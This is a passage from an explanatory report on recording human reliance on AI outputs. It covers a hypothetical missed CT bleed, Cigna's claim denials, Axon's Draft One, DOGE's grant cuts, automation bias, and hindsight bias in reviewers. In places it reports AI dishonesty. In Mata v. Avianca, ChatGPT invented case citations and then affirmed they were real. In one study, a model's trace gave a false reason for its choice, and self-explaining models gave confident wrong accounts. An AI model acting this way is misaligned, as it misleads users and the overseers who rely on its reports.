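| "Earlier report found no bleed" | The passage it retrieved, with the date and a link to the full report |
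| "Detector found nothing suspicious" | The detector's score for each image, if it calculates one |

The record should also show which of these items the radiologist could open from her screen at 02:10. If the date of the old report was one click away, she could have found the error in seconds. If the date was only in the vendor's log, an investigator can use it to explain the mistake but can't expect her to have known it.

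This material is useful whether or not the assistant's stated reasons reflected how it reached its output. An investigator can open the old report and see that the "no bleed" finding was a year out of date, even without knowing how the model used that finding.

### Using a trace as a lead

Even an unreliable trace is worth keeping, because it can point an investigator to a cause that she can then test. Suppose the patient's file holds 40 documents, any of which might have misled the assistant. Removing each one in turn and running the assistant 30 times without it would take 1,200 runs. If the trace mentions last year's report, she can start there. If "no bleed" appears in 29 of 30 drafts with that report in the file and in only 3 of 30 without it, she has good evidence that the report caused the output, whether or not the trace is faithful.

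Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built software that investigates models' behaviour in this way, described in *Would this change your answer?*. In one case, a model had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, which came first in the list, and in its trace it attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. An investigator who tested only the reason in the trace would have missed the main cause, so investigators should also test possible causes that the trace doesn't mention.

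These investigations cost about $1 to $2 each in computing charges. Their results also give some indirect support for keeping traces. Another model predicted whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour, and it did better when the record included a trace (an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 without one). The two sets of tests covered different behaviours, so the trace may not account for the whole difference.

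A trace is still not equivalent to a witness's testimony. A lawyer can ask a witness what she remembers and press her on what she left out. If an investigator asks the assistant a month later why it wrote "no bleed", it will generate a new text from whatever the investigator gives it. Karvonen and colleagues asked models to explain their own behaviour afterwards, and the explanations didn't help other models predict what would change that behaviour. Models that the researchers had trained to explain themselves gave specific, confident answers that were often wrong, and these answers made the best predictors less accurate. An investigator who does ask should file the reply separately from the original trace.

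## What the person saw, knew and did

Even a correct explanation of why the system wrote "no bleed" would leave open whether the radiologist should have believed it. That depends on her decision context, which is what she saw, knew, could check and had time for when she relied on the output. It helps to divide the record of it into four parts, because each comes from a different place:

| Part | What it covers | Record in the CT case | What the record can't show |
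|---|---|---|---|
| Display | What was on the screen, and in what order | The values and warnings the viewer displayed, its layout, and the time each item appeared | Whether she looked at them |
| Knowledge | Training, warnings and past errors | Course material, the notice about the update and who opened it, and any earlier misses the hospital had told her about | Whether she understood or remembered |
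| Opportunity | Time, workload, means of checking and authority to refuse the output | The queue of scans, whether the images had loaded, who was on call, and the hospital's rules on overruling the detector | Whether she felt free to use them |
| Conduct | What she opened, edited or overrode | Images opened and for how long, changes to the draft report, and the time of signing | What she was thinking |

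Her conduct is what she did with the other three, but it is often also the best evidence of them. For example, if she scrolled through the images, they must have loaded.

The order in which a display shows information can matter as much as the information itself. If the list of waiting scans had shown "no bleed" next to the patient's name, she would have read the AI's answer before she could open any images, and she could not have followed the hospital's rule that she read the scan first.

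Even if the notice about the update reached the radiologist, she may have opened it without taking it in, so reviewers can easily overstate what she knew. If a hospital considers an update important, it could ask each radiologist a question about it before their next shift and store the answer.

A person's opportunity to check and challenge an output depends mostly on management. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, asks organisations to give the people who check AI decisions training, a manageable caseload and the authority to challenge the system. If the person had to wake a senior colleague at night to overrule the detector, the record should include that rule too.

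### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The US health insurer Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare each claim with a list of the tests and procedures it accepted for each diagnosis. PXDX was a simple matching program, not a trained model, and a doctor had to sign off on its denials. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

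Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches, and one described doing 50 in ten seconds, so that average doesn't measure how long a doctor looked at any one claim. The volume of denials is stronger evidence that doctors didn't read the files. A company scorecard showed that one doctor had rejected 121,000 claims in two months. Even if she had done nothing else during eight-hour days, she would have had about ten seconds for each claim, which is not enough time to open and read a patient's file.

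Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but it declined to give details. It also said these reviews took place after treatment, so they didn't deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed its denials, and that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to refuse.

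Muney's defence might be correct for many of the claims, and the timing data can't disprove it. If a policy doesn't cover a certain test for a certain illness, one second is enough to apply it. But the data do cast doubt on whether anyone carried out the medical review that many states require before an insurer refuses a claim on medical grounds.

A reviewer who finds that someone spent very little time on a decision should also ask who set the pace. Cigna sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. According to a later ProPublica report, Cigna's dashboards for other work in early 2022 listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. A former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues telling her they couldn't do the job well in that time.

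### How much a short time proves

The 50 seconds in the CT case are much harder to interpret, because an expert can see a lot quickly. In a 1975 experiment, Harold Kundel and Calvin Nodine showed ten radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each. They picked out 70% of the abnormal ones, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they liked. Reading quickly made them less accurate, but a radiologist who spends little time on an image may still have read it.

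How far a short time should count against the radiologist depends on how often careful readers are that fast. Suppose radiologists at this hospital sign without reading the scan in 5% of cases, and 90% of those signatures come within 50 seconds. When they do read the scan, they finish that quickly 15% of the time. Then:

```
chance she didn't read it = (0.05 × 0.90) / (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 24%
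```

The log raises the probability from 5% to 24%, which is enough reason to ask her about it but not enough for a finding. Suppose instead that the log showed the images had been open for only six seconds. If 0.2% of real readings and half of the others are that short, the probability would be 93%.

Long viewing times don't prove care either, since the images may have stayed open for ten minutes while she answered the phone. Even tracking her eyes wouldn't prove that she read them carefully. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to look for nodules in CT scans of the lungs, and added a picture of a gorilla to the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, though most of them had looked straight at it. Timing data can sometimes rule out a careful reading, but they can't prove that one took place. Finer tracking couldn't prove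 it either, and would put staff under closer surveillance.

### The drafts that Axon didn't keep

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns the audio from an officer's body camera into a draft police report. The officer edits the draft, signs a statement that she has reviewed it, and copies it into the police records system. In 2025 the digital rights group EFF reported that the draft disappeared when she closed the window. The audit log recorded that she had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not which words she had written.

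An Axon manager had said this was "by design", because the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version of a report. EFF answered that Draft One, unlike a word processor, adds a second author. EFF campaigns against police use of the product, but it is right about this. The officer relied on the AI's draft, and without that draft a reviewer can't tell whether she introduced an error or accepted one the AI made.

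California changed the rules with a law known as SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026 as section 13663 of the California Penal Code. If an officer writes a report with AI, her agency must:

- state in the report that AI wrote all or part of it, and identify the program
- have her sign to confirm that she reviewed the report and that its facts are correct
- keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report
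- keep an audit trail for the same period that identifies the user and any footage the AI worked from.

The California Legislature (2025) started with a stricter bill that would have required the software to keep every later change and the audit trail to identify who made it. A police lobbying group objected to the burden on short-staffed forces, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025), and the final law is narrower. Axon told KVPR it would comply. Fresno police, who already used Draft One, didn't expect the new rules to be especially burdensome.

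Keeping the first draft and the final report lets a reviewer see what the officer changed, which is the most important thing to know, but it doesn't always reveal where a statement came from. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), an officer can dictate or type extra details before the software writes the draft. Axon logs that she did so but doesn't store the details. If the first draft contains the words "he reached for his waistband", they may have come from the recording or the officer, or the AI may have invented them. The reviewer can rule out the recording by listening to it, but then has only the officer's word on whether she added the statement or the AI invented it. A hospital whose report-drafting assistant accepts dictation should keep the dictation as well as the draft.

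Axon's feature for keeping original drafts is off by default so that agencies can update their policies first. When turned on, it saves only the unedited original. By default, people in a newly created user role can generate drafts from transcripts but can't watch the video unless an administrator allows it. A reviewer would need to know this before blaming someone for not comparing the draft with the footage.

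The guide also shows how hard it is to measure conduct. An agency can require officers to change between 10% and 40% of the words in a draft before they submit it. Moving words around counts as a change, so an officer could meet the target and leave every factual error in place. An officer whose draft was already accurate would have to make pointless edits.

### When nobody ever disagrees

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. Staff from DOGE, an office set up to cut government spending, had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.) They told it to answer yes or no with a brief explanation.

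Grant recipients and scholarly associations sued, and the federal court for the Southern District of New York ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026). Judge McMahon found that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The government had defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's directives and reduce spending. It also suggested that any sorting of grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this argument because the government had chosen the tool.

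The law firm Sidley's *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense* reports the judge's finding that the people involved hadn't looked at the grant applications. ChatGPT's reasons connected even a study of whaling with DEI. The judge found "not a scintilla of evidence" that anyone had meaningfully reviewed these reasons before adopting them, and no example of anyone reading one, disagreeing and doing something else.

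MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* notes that McMahon also permanently barred the government from giving effect to the cancellations. Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* reports that the case has since gone to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit. Her ruling may therefore not be final.

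Constant agreement is not damning in itself. McMahon's opinion also describes how the agency normally awarded grants. Its heads accepted the recommendations of an expert council more than 90% of the time, because they trusted the peer review behind them. How many disagreements a reviewer should expect depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often a check would reveal it:

| | Cases | Wrong | Errors a check would catch | Expected disagreements | Chance of none |
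|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed detector | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 80% | 0.8 | 45% |
| ChatGPT's reasons | 1,400 | 1 in 10 | 50% | 70 | almost zero |

The figures for ChatGPT are invented, and the table counts only the disagreements in which the person is right. A careful radiologist could easily review 1,000 "no bleed" results without correctly overruling one, but someone who carefully read 1,400 of ChatGPT's reasons would almost certainly have disagreed with some of them.

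The case also shows why a record of what people knew has to cover everyone who handles an output. The employee who wrote the prompts testified that he hadn't defined DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it, according to the Miami Herald. ChatGPT's answers then went into a spreadsheet alongside recommendations from the agency's staff. Anyone who received such a spreadsheet would need to know which entries came from ChatGPT before deciding how far to trust them.

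### The chat in Mata v. Avianca

A chat log is an unusually full record of what the user did, because she has to type what she wants. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers for a passenger suing an airline over an injury filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Steven Schwartz had done the research, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases.

Schwartz later gave the court his chat history. He had first asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy extended the deadline for suing, then asked for case law to support that argument, and then for more. When he later asked whether one of the cases was real, ChatGPT said it was and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. Schwartz had told the court in an affidavit that he used ChatGPT to "supplement" his research, but at a hearing Judge Kevin Castel got him to admit that he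 had done no other research that produced results.

The chat shows what Schwartz asked for, and other records show which warnings he had. He had searched for one of the cases without finding it, and assumed it was unpublished or hard to get. On 15 March the airline's lawyers wrote that they couldn't find several of the cases. In April the court ordered Schwartz's side to provide copies of the cases, and they supplied text that ChatGPT had generated.

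By the checking formula, Schwartz's reliance was unreasonable from the start, since looking up a case takes minutes, and it became much less reasonable with each warning. Castel wrote that the case would have looked different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after the airline's brief or his own orders. He found they had acted in bad faith and fined them and their firm $5,000. The firm disagreed, saying they had made a good-faith mistake in not realising that the software could invent cases.

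Asking ChatGPT whether its own answer was true was not an independent check, though it may have felt like one. A record containing only "user verified citation" would have hidden this.

### Qualified people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to give too much weight to a machine's advice. It affects experts too. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on the standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were deliberately wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

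| Radiologists | AI's rating was correct | AI's rating was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Choosing among several neighbouring ratings is more subjective than deciding whether a scan shows a bleed, so the effect may be smaller in the CT case. A closer comparison is a pilot study by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?* (2023), in which six radiologists read chest X-rays and judged whether patients needed a follow-up scan. When a supposed AI wrongly called an X-ray normal, the radiologists missed the problem 33% of the time, compared with 2.7% when they read the same images without AI. The supposed AI made this error on only four X-rays, so the exact figures are uncertain.

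That 33% came from a session in which the radiologists believed the hospital would keep the AI's results. When they believed it wouldn't, they missed 26.7%. They also went along with more of the AI's false alarms when they thought the results would be kept (86.0% against 80.5%). Keeping a record may therefore change the decision it describes, perhaps because people don't want it on record that they ignored a warning.

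Training doesn't reliably protect people from being misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could all consult a language model's advice on six cases. Doctors whose advice contained planted errors in three cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct advice. A training certificate in the radiologist's file is therefore weak evidence that she could have resisted a wrong "no bleed".

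These experiments don't make it reasonable to follow wrong advice just because most colleagues would. Their main lesson is for the hospital. The earlier figure of 0.8 for d, the chance that a slow reading would catch a missed bleed, assumed that the AI's answer was hidden. If seeing "no bleed" first halves d to 0.4, a hospital that relies on its radiologists to catch the detector's errors will catch only half as many as it expects. The hospital chose the order of the display, so it is responsible for much of that loss. It could set the viewer to hide the result until the radiologist enters her own finding, then let her look again. This would also record her first impression, and might influence jurors if the case went to court.

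### Reasons written at the time

A short note of why the radiologist accepted the output would help reviewers understand what she was thinking, which records of clicks and timing can't show. An explanation she gave later would probably be longer, but by then she would know about the bleed and which reasons would help her. Schwartz's "supplement" shows how such an account can differ from what happened. A later account can still be honest and useful, as long as it is marked with the date she gave it.

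Financial auditors have worked for decades under rules about what to record. They make many judgements while examining a company's accounts, and they keep working papers as evidence of what they did. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's documentation standard, AS 1215, requires that an "experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" be able to understand from these papers what the auditors did, what evidence they obtained, what they concluded, and who did and reviewed the work. The international standard, ISA 230, expressly includes significant professional judgements.

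Other parts of the American standard deal with the temptation to improve the file afterwards:

- Auditors must document information that contradicts their final conclusion.
- After the file is complete, they may add to it but not delete anything. Each addition needs a date, the name of the person who made it, and a reason.
- If the papers don't show that the auditors did some necessary work, a spoken explanation isn't enough to prove it, although it can clarify other written evidence.

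People sometimes break rules like these. In 2016 the Board fined Deloitte's Brazilian firm $8 million for violations that included altering working papers to mislead inspectors.

For the CT case, the equivalent test is whether an experienced radiologist with no connection to the hospital could understand from the record why her colleague accepted "no bleed". Because the reviewer is an expert, the record doesn't have to explain what a bleed looks like. The reviewer also need only understand the judgement, not agree with it.

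But an audit takes weeks, and a radiologist on a night shift can't write a memo about every scan. One solution is to ask for reasons only when something is out of the ordinary. The ICO wants organisations to log each time a person overrides the AI, and why. That log alone would contain nothing about the missed bleed, because the radiologist agreed with the detector. The ICO also wants organisations to log what reviewers considered in reaching their final decisions, which would cover agreement too. As a compromise, the hospital could ask radiologists to write a sentence of explanation when they accept a result despite a warning, such as a mismatch between the version in use and the one in the validation report. It could ask for the same on a random sample of other scans.

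### Will required reasons become boilerplate?

One objection is that people who have to give reasons hundreds of times a week will paste in the same sentence. By default, every officer who uses Draft One already signs the same statement that she has reviewed the report "in detail", whether she spent an hour on it or a minute. Her signature makes her responsible for the report, but it is almost no evidence that she read it.

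A reason is more useful when it is specific enough for others to check, as Cigna's letters to one patient, Nick van Terheyden, show. Cigna first told him that his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency was not "medically necessary", a reason it could have given any patient. When he appealed, a second doctor refused because his records contained no earlier diagnosis of the deficiency. That reason was poor, but it was specific enough for anyone to see that he needed the test to get the diagnosis. An independent reviewer later found the test necessary, and Cigna paid.

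The hospital should therefore ask for facts that someone can compare with another record, not for assurances. A reviewer can check "Movement blurred the lowest images, relied on the detector there" by opening those images, whereas "Images reviewed, agree with AI" could appear on any report. The form should also accept "no separate reason", because a radiologist who has no reason but must give one will invent it. If the same sentence appears on 400 of her reports, a reviewer can disregard it, and the hospital can learn that its form isn't working.

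A hospital can also test attention directly. Draft One has an optional setting that plants absurd errors in a draft, such as a spy network of trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. This catches people who don't read at all, but someone who skims will notice an absurd error and may still miss a wrong street name. The ICO suggests a more demanding test, in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information to see whether their checks are meaningful. For the bleed detector, the hospital could add old scans with known bleeds to the night's queue, label them "no bleed", and reveal the test before anyone acted on the report. Radiologists would have to know that such tests took place, and the extra scans would take time from real patients. But the hospital could then measure d for its own staff under real conditions, which it can't do from written reasons.

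Software can now write the reasons as well. If the report-drafting assistant adds "Movement blurred the lowest images" and the radiologist leaves it in, that sentence is another output she accepted, so the record has to show which words she wrote herself.

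## How reviewers judge reliance once they know the outcome

Even with a good record, reviewers will usually know the outcome, for example that a patient had a bleed. This can distort their judgement in two ways. Hindsight bias leads them to overestimate how foreseeable the outcome was. Outcome bias leads them to judge the decision by how it turned out rather than by how good it was at the time.

The checking formula helps to tell hindsight bias from outcome bias. A reviewer with hindsight bias overestimates q, the chance that "no bleed" was wrong, or d, the chance that a check would have caught the error. (A bleed is much easier to see if you know it is there.) A reviewer with outcome bias may accept that q was only 1 in 1,000 and that a check wasn't worth making, but still think worse of the radiologist because the patient came to harm. A recorded error rate may help with hindsight bias,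 but it won't help with outcome bias, because that reviewer already has the right figure.

### Why errors look foreseeable afterwards

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003) describes the classic experiments on hindsight. Fischhoff gave students in Israel short accounts of real but unfamiliar events, each with four possible endings. One account was about a war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students estimated the chance of each ending without knowing which had happened. Others first read that a particular ending had happened, though most of them were given a false one.

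In one group, students who didn't know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of winning, and those who had read that the British won gave them 57.2%. In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons of this kind, students thought an outcome was more likely if they believed it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

What the students believed about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale, students who didn't know the result rated the relevance of this fact at 4.28, and those who thought the British had won rated it at 5.78. In the CT case, a notice about the update that looked routine when it arrived could seem like an obvious warning once everyone knows about the bleed.

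On average, learning the ending roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If it did the same to a reviewer of the CT case, they would judge an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to be about 1 in 510. A check would seem worth 1.6 slow readings instead of 0.8, so the reviewer would wrongly see the reliance as unreasonable. The effect on such a rare event could be larger or smaller, since the least likely ending in the experiments had a 6% chance.

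Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helps. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as if they hadn't known the outcome, their estimates still rose by 9.2 points. However, FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat the 1975 study and one successful one. The successful one, with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people had to ignore the outcome.

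### Good decisions that end badly

An experimenter who wants to isolate outcome bias has to stop people from revising the probabilities after they learn the outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, did this by stating the probabilities. In one story, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would probably add five years to his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

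Across all the matched stories in this experiment, a good ending raised the rating by 0.70. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether they ought to take the outcome into account. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias. Four of the eight wrongly believed that the outcome hadn't influenced them.

Baron and Hershey also used gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know, because the students might have suspected the physician of knowing more than the story revealed. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his choice to gamble at 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the safe $200, they rated his choice lower if he would have won the gamble.

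Later studies found the bias again. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, a replication of the first experiment, gave each participant only one version of the bypass story. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, includes a test that paired the bad outcome with the better decision. Participants who read that the patient died were told that the operation's risk was 2%, while the others were told it was 8%. The first group still rated the decision lower, at 0.88 against 1.66.

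The outcome is sometimes valid evidence about a decision. Baron and Hershey point out that if a reviewer doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reasonable clue that she had reason to expect it. The clue becomes worthless once the reviewer has all of the decision-maker's information. This is one of the best arguments for recording the decision context. A reviewer who can look up the error rate and warnings the radiologist had doesn't need to guess them from the patient's bleed.

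### Experts do it too

Students are not safety investigators, but experienced doctors show a similar pattern. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had caused harm and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 practising anaesthetists to rate the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

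The share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury was changed to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when a permanent injury was changed to a temporary one. The effect was significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

Some of this could be reasonable inference, since a case summary leaves things out and a severe injury might be a sign of an unrecorded mistake. That is unlikely to account for all 31 points. The anaesthetists also had no written criteria and relied on their own sense of prudent practice, as many hospital panels do.

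In the CT case, the verdict on the radiologist could therefore depend on how the patient recovered. A panel might well call her reading acceptable if the colleague who found the bleed eleven hours later was in time to prevent lasting damage, but might not if the patient died, even though the radiologist's actions before 02:10:50 would be the same either way.

### Mock juries and an AI's treatment advice

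None of these decisions involved AI. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, studied how potential jurors judge a doctor who follows or rejects an AI's advice. Some lawyers had warned that doctors would avoid unusual AI recommendations, even good ones, because the law favours standard care.

The study recruited 2,000 American adults in March 2020 and analysed the answers of the 1,356 who passed the comprehension checks. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard dose or five times as much, the physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

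Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinion often decides the case. The table gives the average ratings:

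| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted advice to give the unusual dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | statistically equivalent to 6.03 |
| Rejected advice to give the unusual dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

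In every group, the physician was judged most favorably, or tied for most favorably, when accepting standard advice, and least favorably when rejecting it. Rejecting unusual advice gave little or no protection. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people care whether the treatment was standard and whether the AI had recommended it. They found the same pattern when they asked whether most physicians would have made the same decision.

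Tacconelli and colleagues consider their American results a successful replication. The pattern recurred, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. They also think the two-factor account fits the German physicians' ratings, but a simpler rule, that following the AI is more reasonable than rejecting it, fits them about as well. The physicians came from four university hospitals and may have less experience of court work than the experts judges appoint.

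These studies can't measure outcome bias, because the patient came to harm in every version. That design also means the AI was wrong when the physician accepted its advice and right when he rejected it. Participants who penalized him for rejecting advice may therefore have been punishing him partly for overruling advice that only hindsight shows was good.

To separate the two, an experimenter would also have to vary the outcome. In one experiment in *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (Pezzo and Pezzo, 2006), 59 students read about a doctor who either had or hadn't used a computerised decision aid, and whose diagnosis was right or wrong. This design varies the outcome, but it compares using an aid with not using one. A reviewer of the CT case needs a comparison between following the AI and overruling it, with good and bad outcomes for each.

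### Mock juries and a missed brain bleed

The experiments closest to the CT case come from a group led by Michael Bernstein, who also ran the pilot study with chest X-rays. In the group's 2025 experiment in *NEJM AI*, more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in one of two lawsuits against a radiologist, one of which concerned a missed brain bleed. The experiment varied what the jurors learned about the AI and kept the radiologist's mistake the same. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* reports the results.

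*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, published in March 2026, describes a second experiment, in which 282 people read about a patient who went to an emergency department with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which makes bleeding worse, and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it twice, before and after seeing the result.

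| What the jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| **2025 experiment** | |
| No AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors knew its false omission rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |
| **2026 experiment** | |
| The AI found the bleed, one reading | 74.7% |
| The AI found the bleed, one reading before the result and one after | 52.9% |

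The CT case resembles the second and third rows, because the detector missed the bleed too. An AI that made the same mistake helped the radiologist only slightly, but disclosing its error rate helped him a good deal. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is nearly perfect, and are more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicts it once they know that it makes mistakes. When the AI and the radiologist agree, the error rate may instead help because a low rate for negative results suggests that trusting this one was sensible, as the checking formula also implies.

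The effect of a second reading is harder to explain. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist in the experiment's scenario overruled it. Jurors may have thought that someone who looked twice had taken more care. The two versions differ in both the number of readings and whether one came before the AI's result, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

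It also can't show whether a second reading would help the radiologist in the CT case. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that nobody yet knows whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality. All these jurors read a short summary on their own, whereas real jurors hear from experts on both sides and argue with each other before they decide.

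### How the record can mislead

A third of jurors sided with the patient in one version of the case and three quarters in another, though the radiologist made the same mistake in both. Whoever designs the record, or chooses which parts of it a court sees, can therefore influence the verdict. That isn't necessarily a fault, since an alert is a real reason to look again and jurors should know if a radiologist had one. But even an accurate entry can mislead jurors if they don't have the facts needed to interpret it.

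When bleeds are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. The radiologist learns from experience to expect this, but the jurors hear about only one alarm, which was correct. The record should therefore also include the share of alarms that had proved false by the time of that alarm.

When a result arrived matters just as much. Suppose a slow detector had flagged a bleed at 02:12, a minute after the radiologist signed her report. If the hospital's archive stores the AI's findings with the images, as *Radiologist burnout* says some institutions do, a juror who opened the file would see a correct warning next to her wrong report. In a survey of radiologists who used a bleed detector, one worried that the software "could potentially 'frame' me". A record of when the warning was displayed would show that the radiologist in this example signed before she could have seen it.

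An error rate can mislead jurors in favour of the radiologist or the hospital. The figure of 1 in 1,000 would probably persuade some jurors, but it came from a test of the previous version. If the hospital's lawyer quoted it without saying so, jurors would be more lenient towards the hospital because of a figure that it had failed to check for the current version. Anyone who quotes the figure should always state which version was tested and when.

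A hospital could adopt double reading for legal protection. The software would record two readings even if the first lasted three seconds, so reviewers need a record of how long each one took.

### Deferring to the AI for protection

If jurors punish radiologists for overruling an AI that turns out to be right, radiologists may start agreeing with it against their own judgement, which is sometimes called defensive deference. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's jury experiments, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI is too risky for radiologists, because if they are wrong, it "will be used against" them. Patients then face anxiety and unnecessary tests.

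Doctors order a head scan before giving a stroke patient a clot-dissolving drug because the drug is dangerous if the patient has a bleed. If the AI wrongly flags a bleed and the radiologist reports it just because the AI did, the patient could miss a treatment he needed. Such cases are less likely to reach a jury than a missed bleed, so radiologists are mostly under pressure to report the bleeds that the AI flags.

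Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read scans remotely and had an approved bleed detector. These are the shares who agreed with four of the statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I feel legally vulnerable if I override the AI | 32.3% |
| Frequent false alarms make me second-guess my decisions | 30.8% |
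| I look less thoroughly at a scan that the AI calls negative | 6.2% |
| I trust the AI when it conflicts with my first impression | 3.1% |

About a third felt exposed, but only two of the 65 trusted the AI over themselves. Defensive deference is still possible, because a radiologist can think the AI is wrong and go along with it anyway. The survey had no question about how often that happened, and people may not admit to it or to looking less carefully. Bernstein's pilot study has more direct evidence, though from only six radiologists. They accepted more false alarms when they believed the hospital would keep the AI's results.

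In the 2026 jury experiment, a radiologist who did one reading before seeing the AI's result and another after it, then overruled the AI, fared about as well with jurors as one who had no AI. Hiding the detector's result until radiologists have entered their own finding might therefore also make it safer for them to disagree with it.

### Hiding the outcome from the first reviewer

People can't ignore a known outcome even when told to, so the surest remedy is to withhold it. The hospital could give a first reviewer only the entries up to the signature at 02:10:50. The reviewer would write down whether the reliance was reasonable, and the hospital would seal that opinion before revealing the bleed. In a second stage, with the outcome known, reviewers would assess what caused the harm and how bad it was.

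There is only indirect evidence that hiding the outcome from reviewers helps. Caplan and colleagues showed that changing the outcome changes experts' opinions, but all their anaesthetists knew of some injury, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have judged the same cases without knowing of one. Hiding the outcome also works only if the record shows what the radiologist had in front of her, because otherwise the reviewer has almost no basis for a judgment.

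Reviewers will also guess that the outcome was bad, because hospitals rarely ask for an opinion on a scan when the case went well.

### Mixing in cases that ended well

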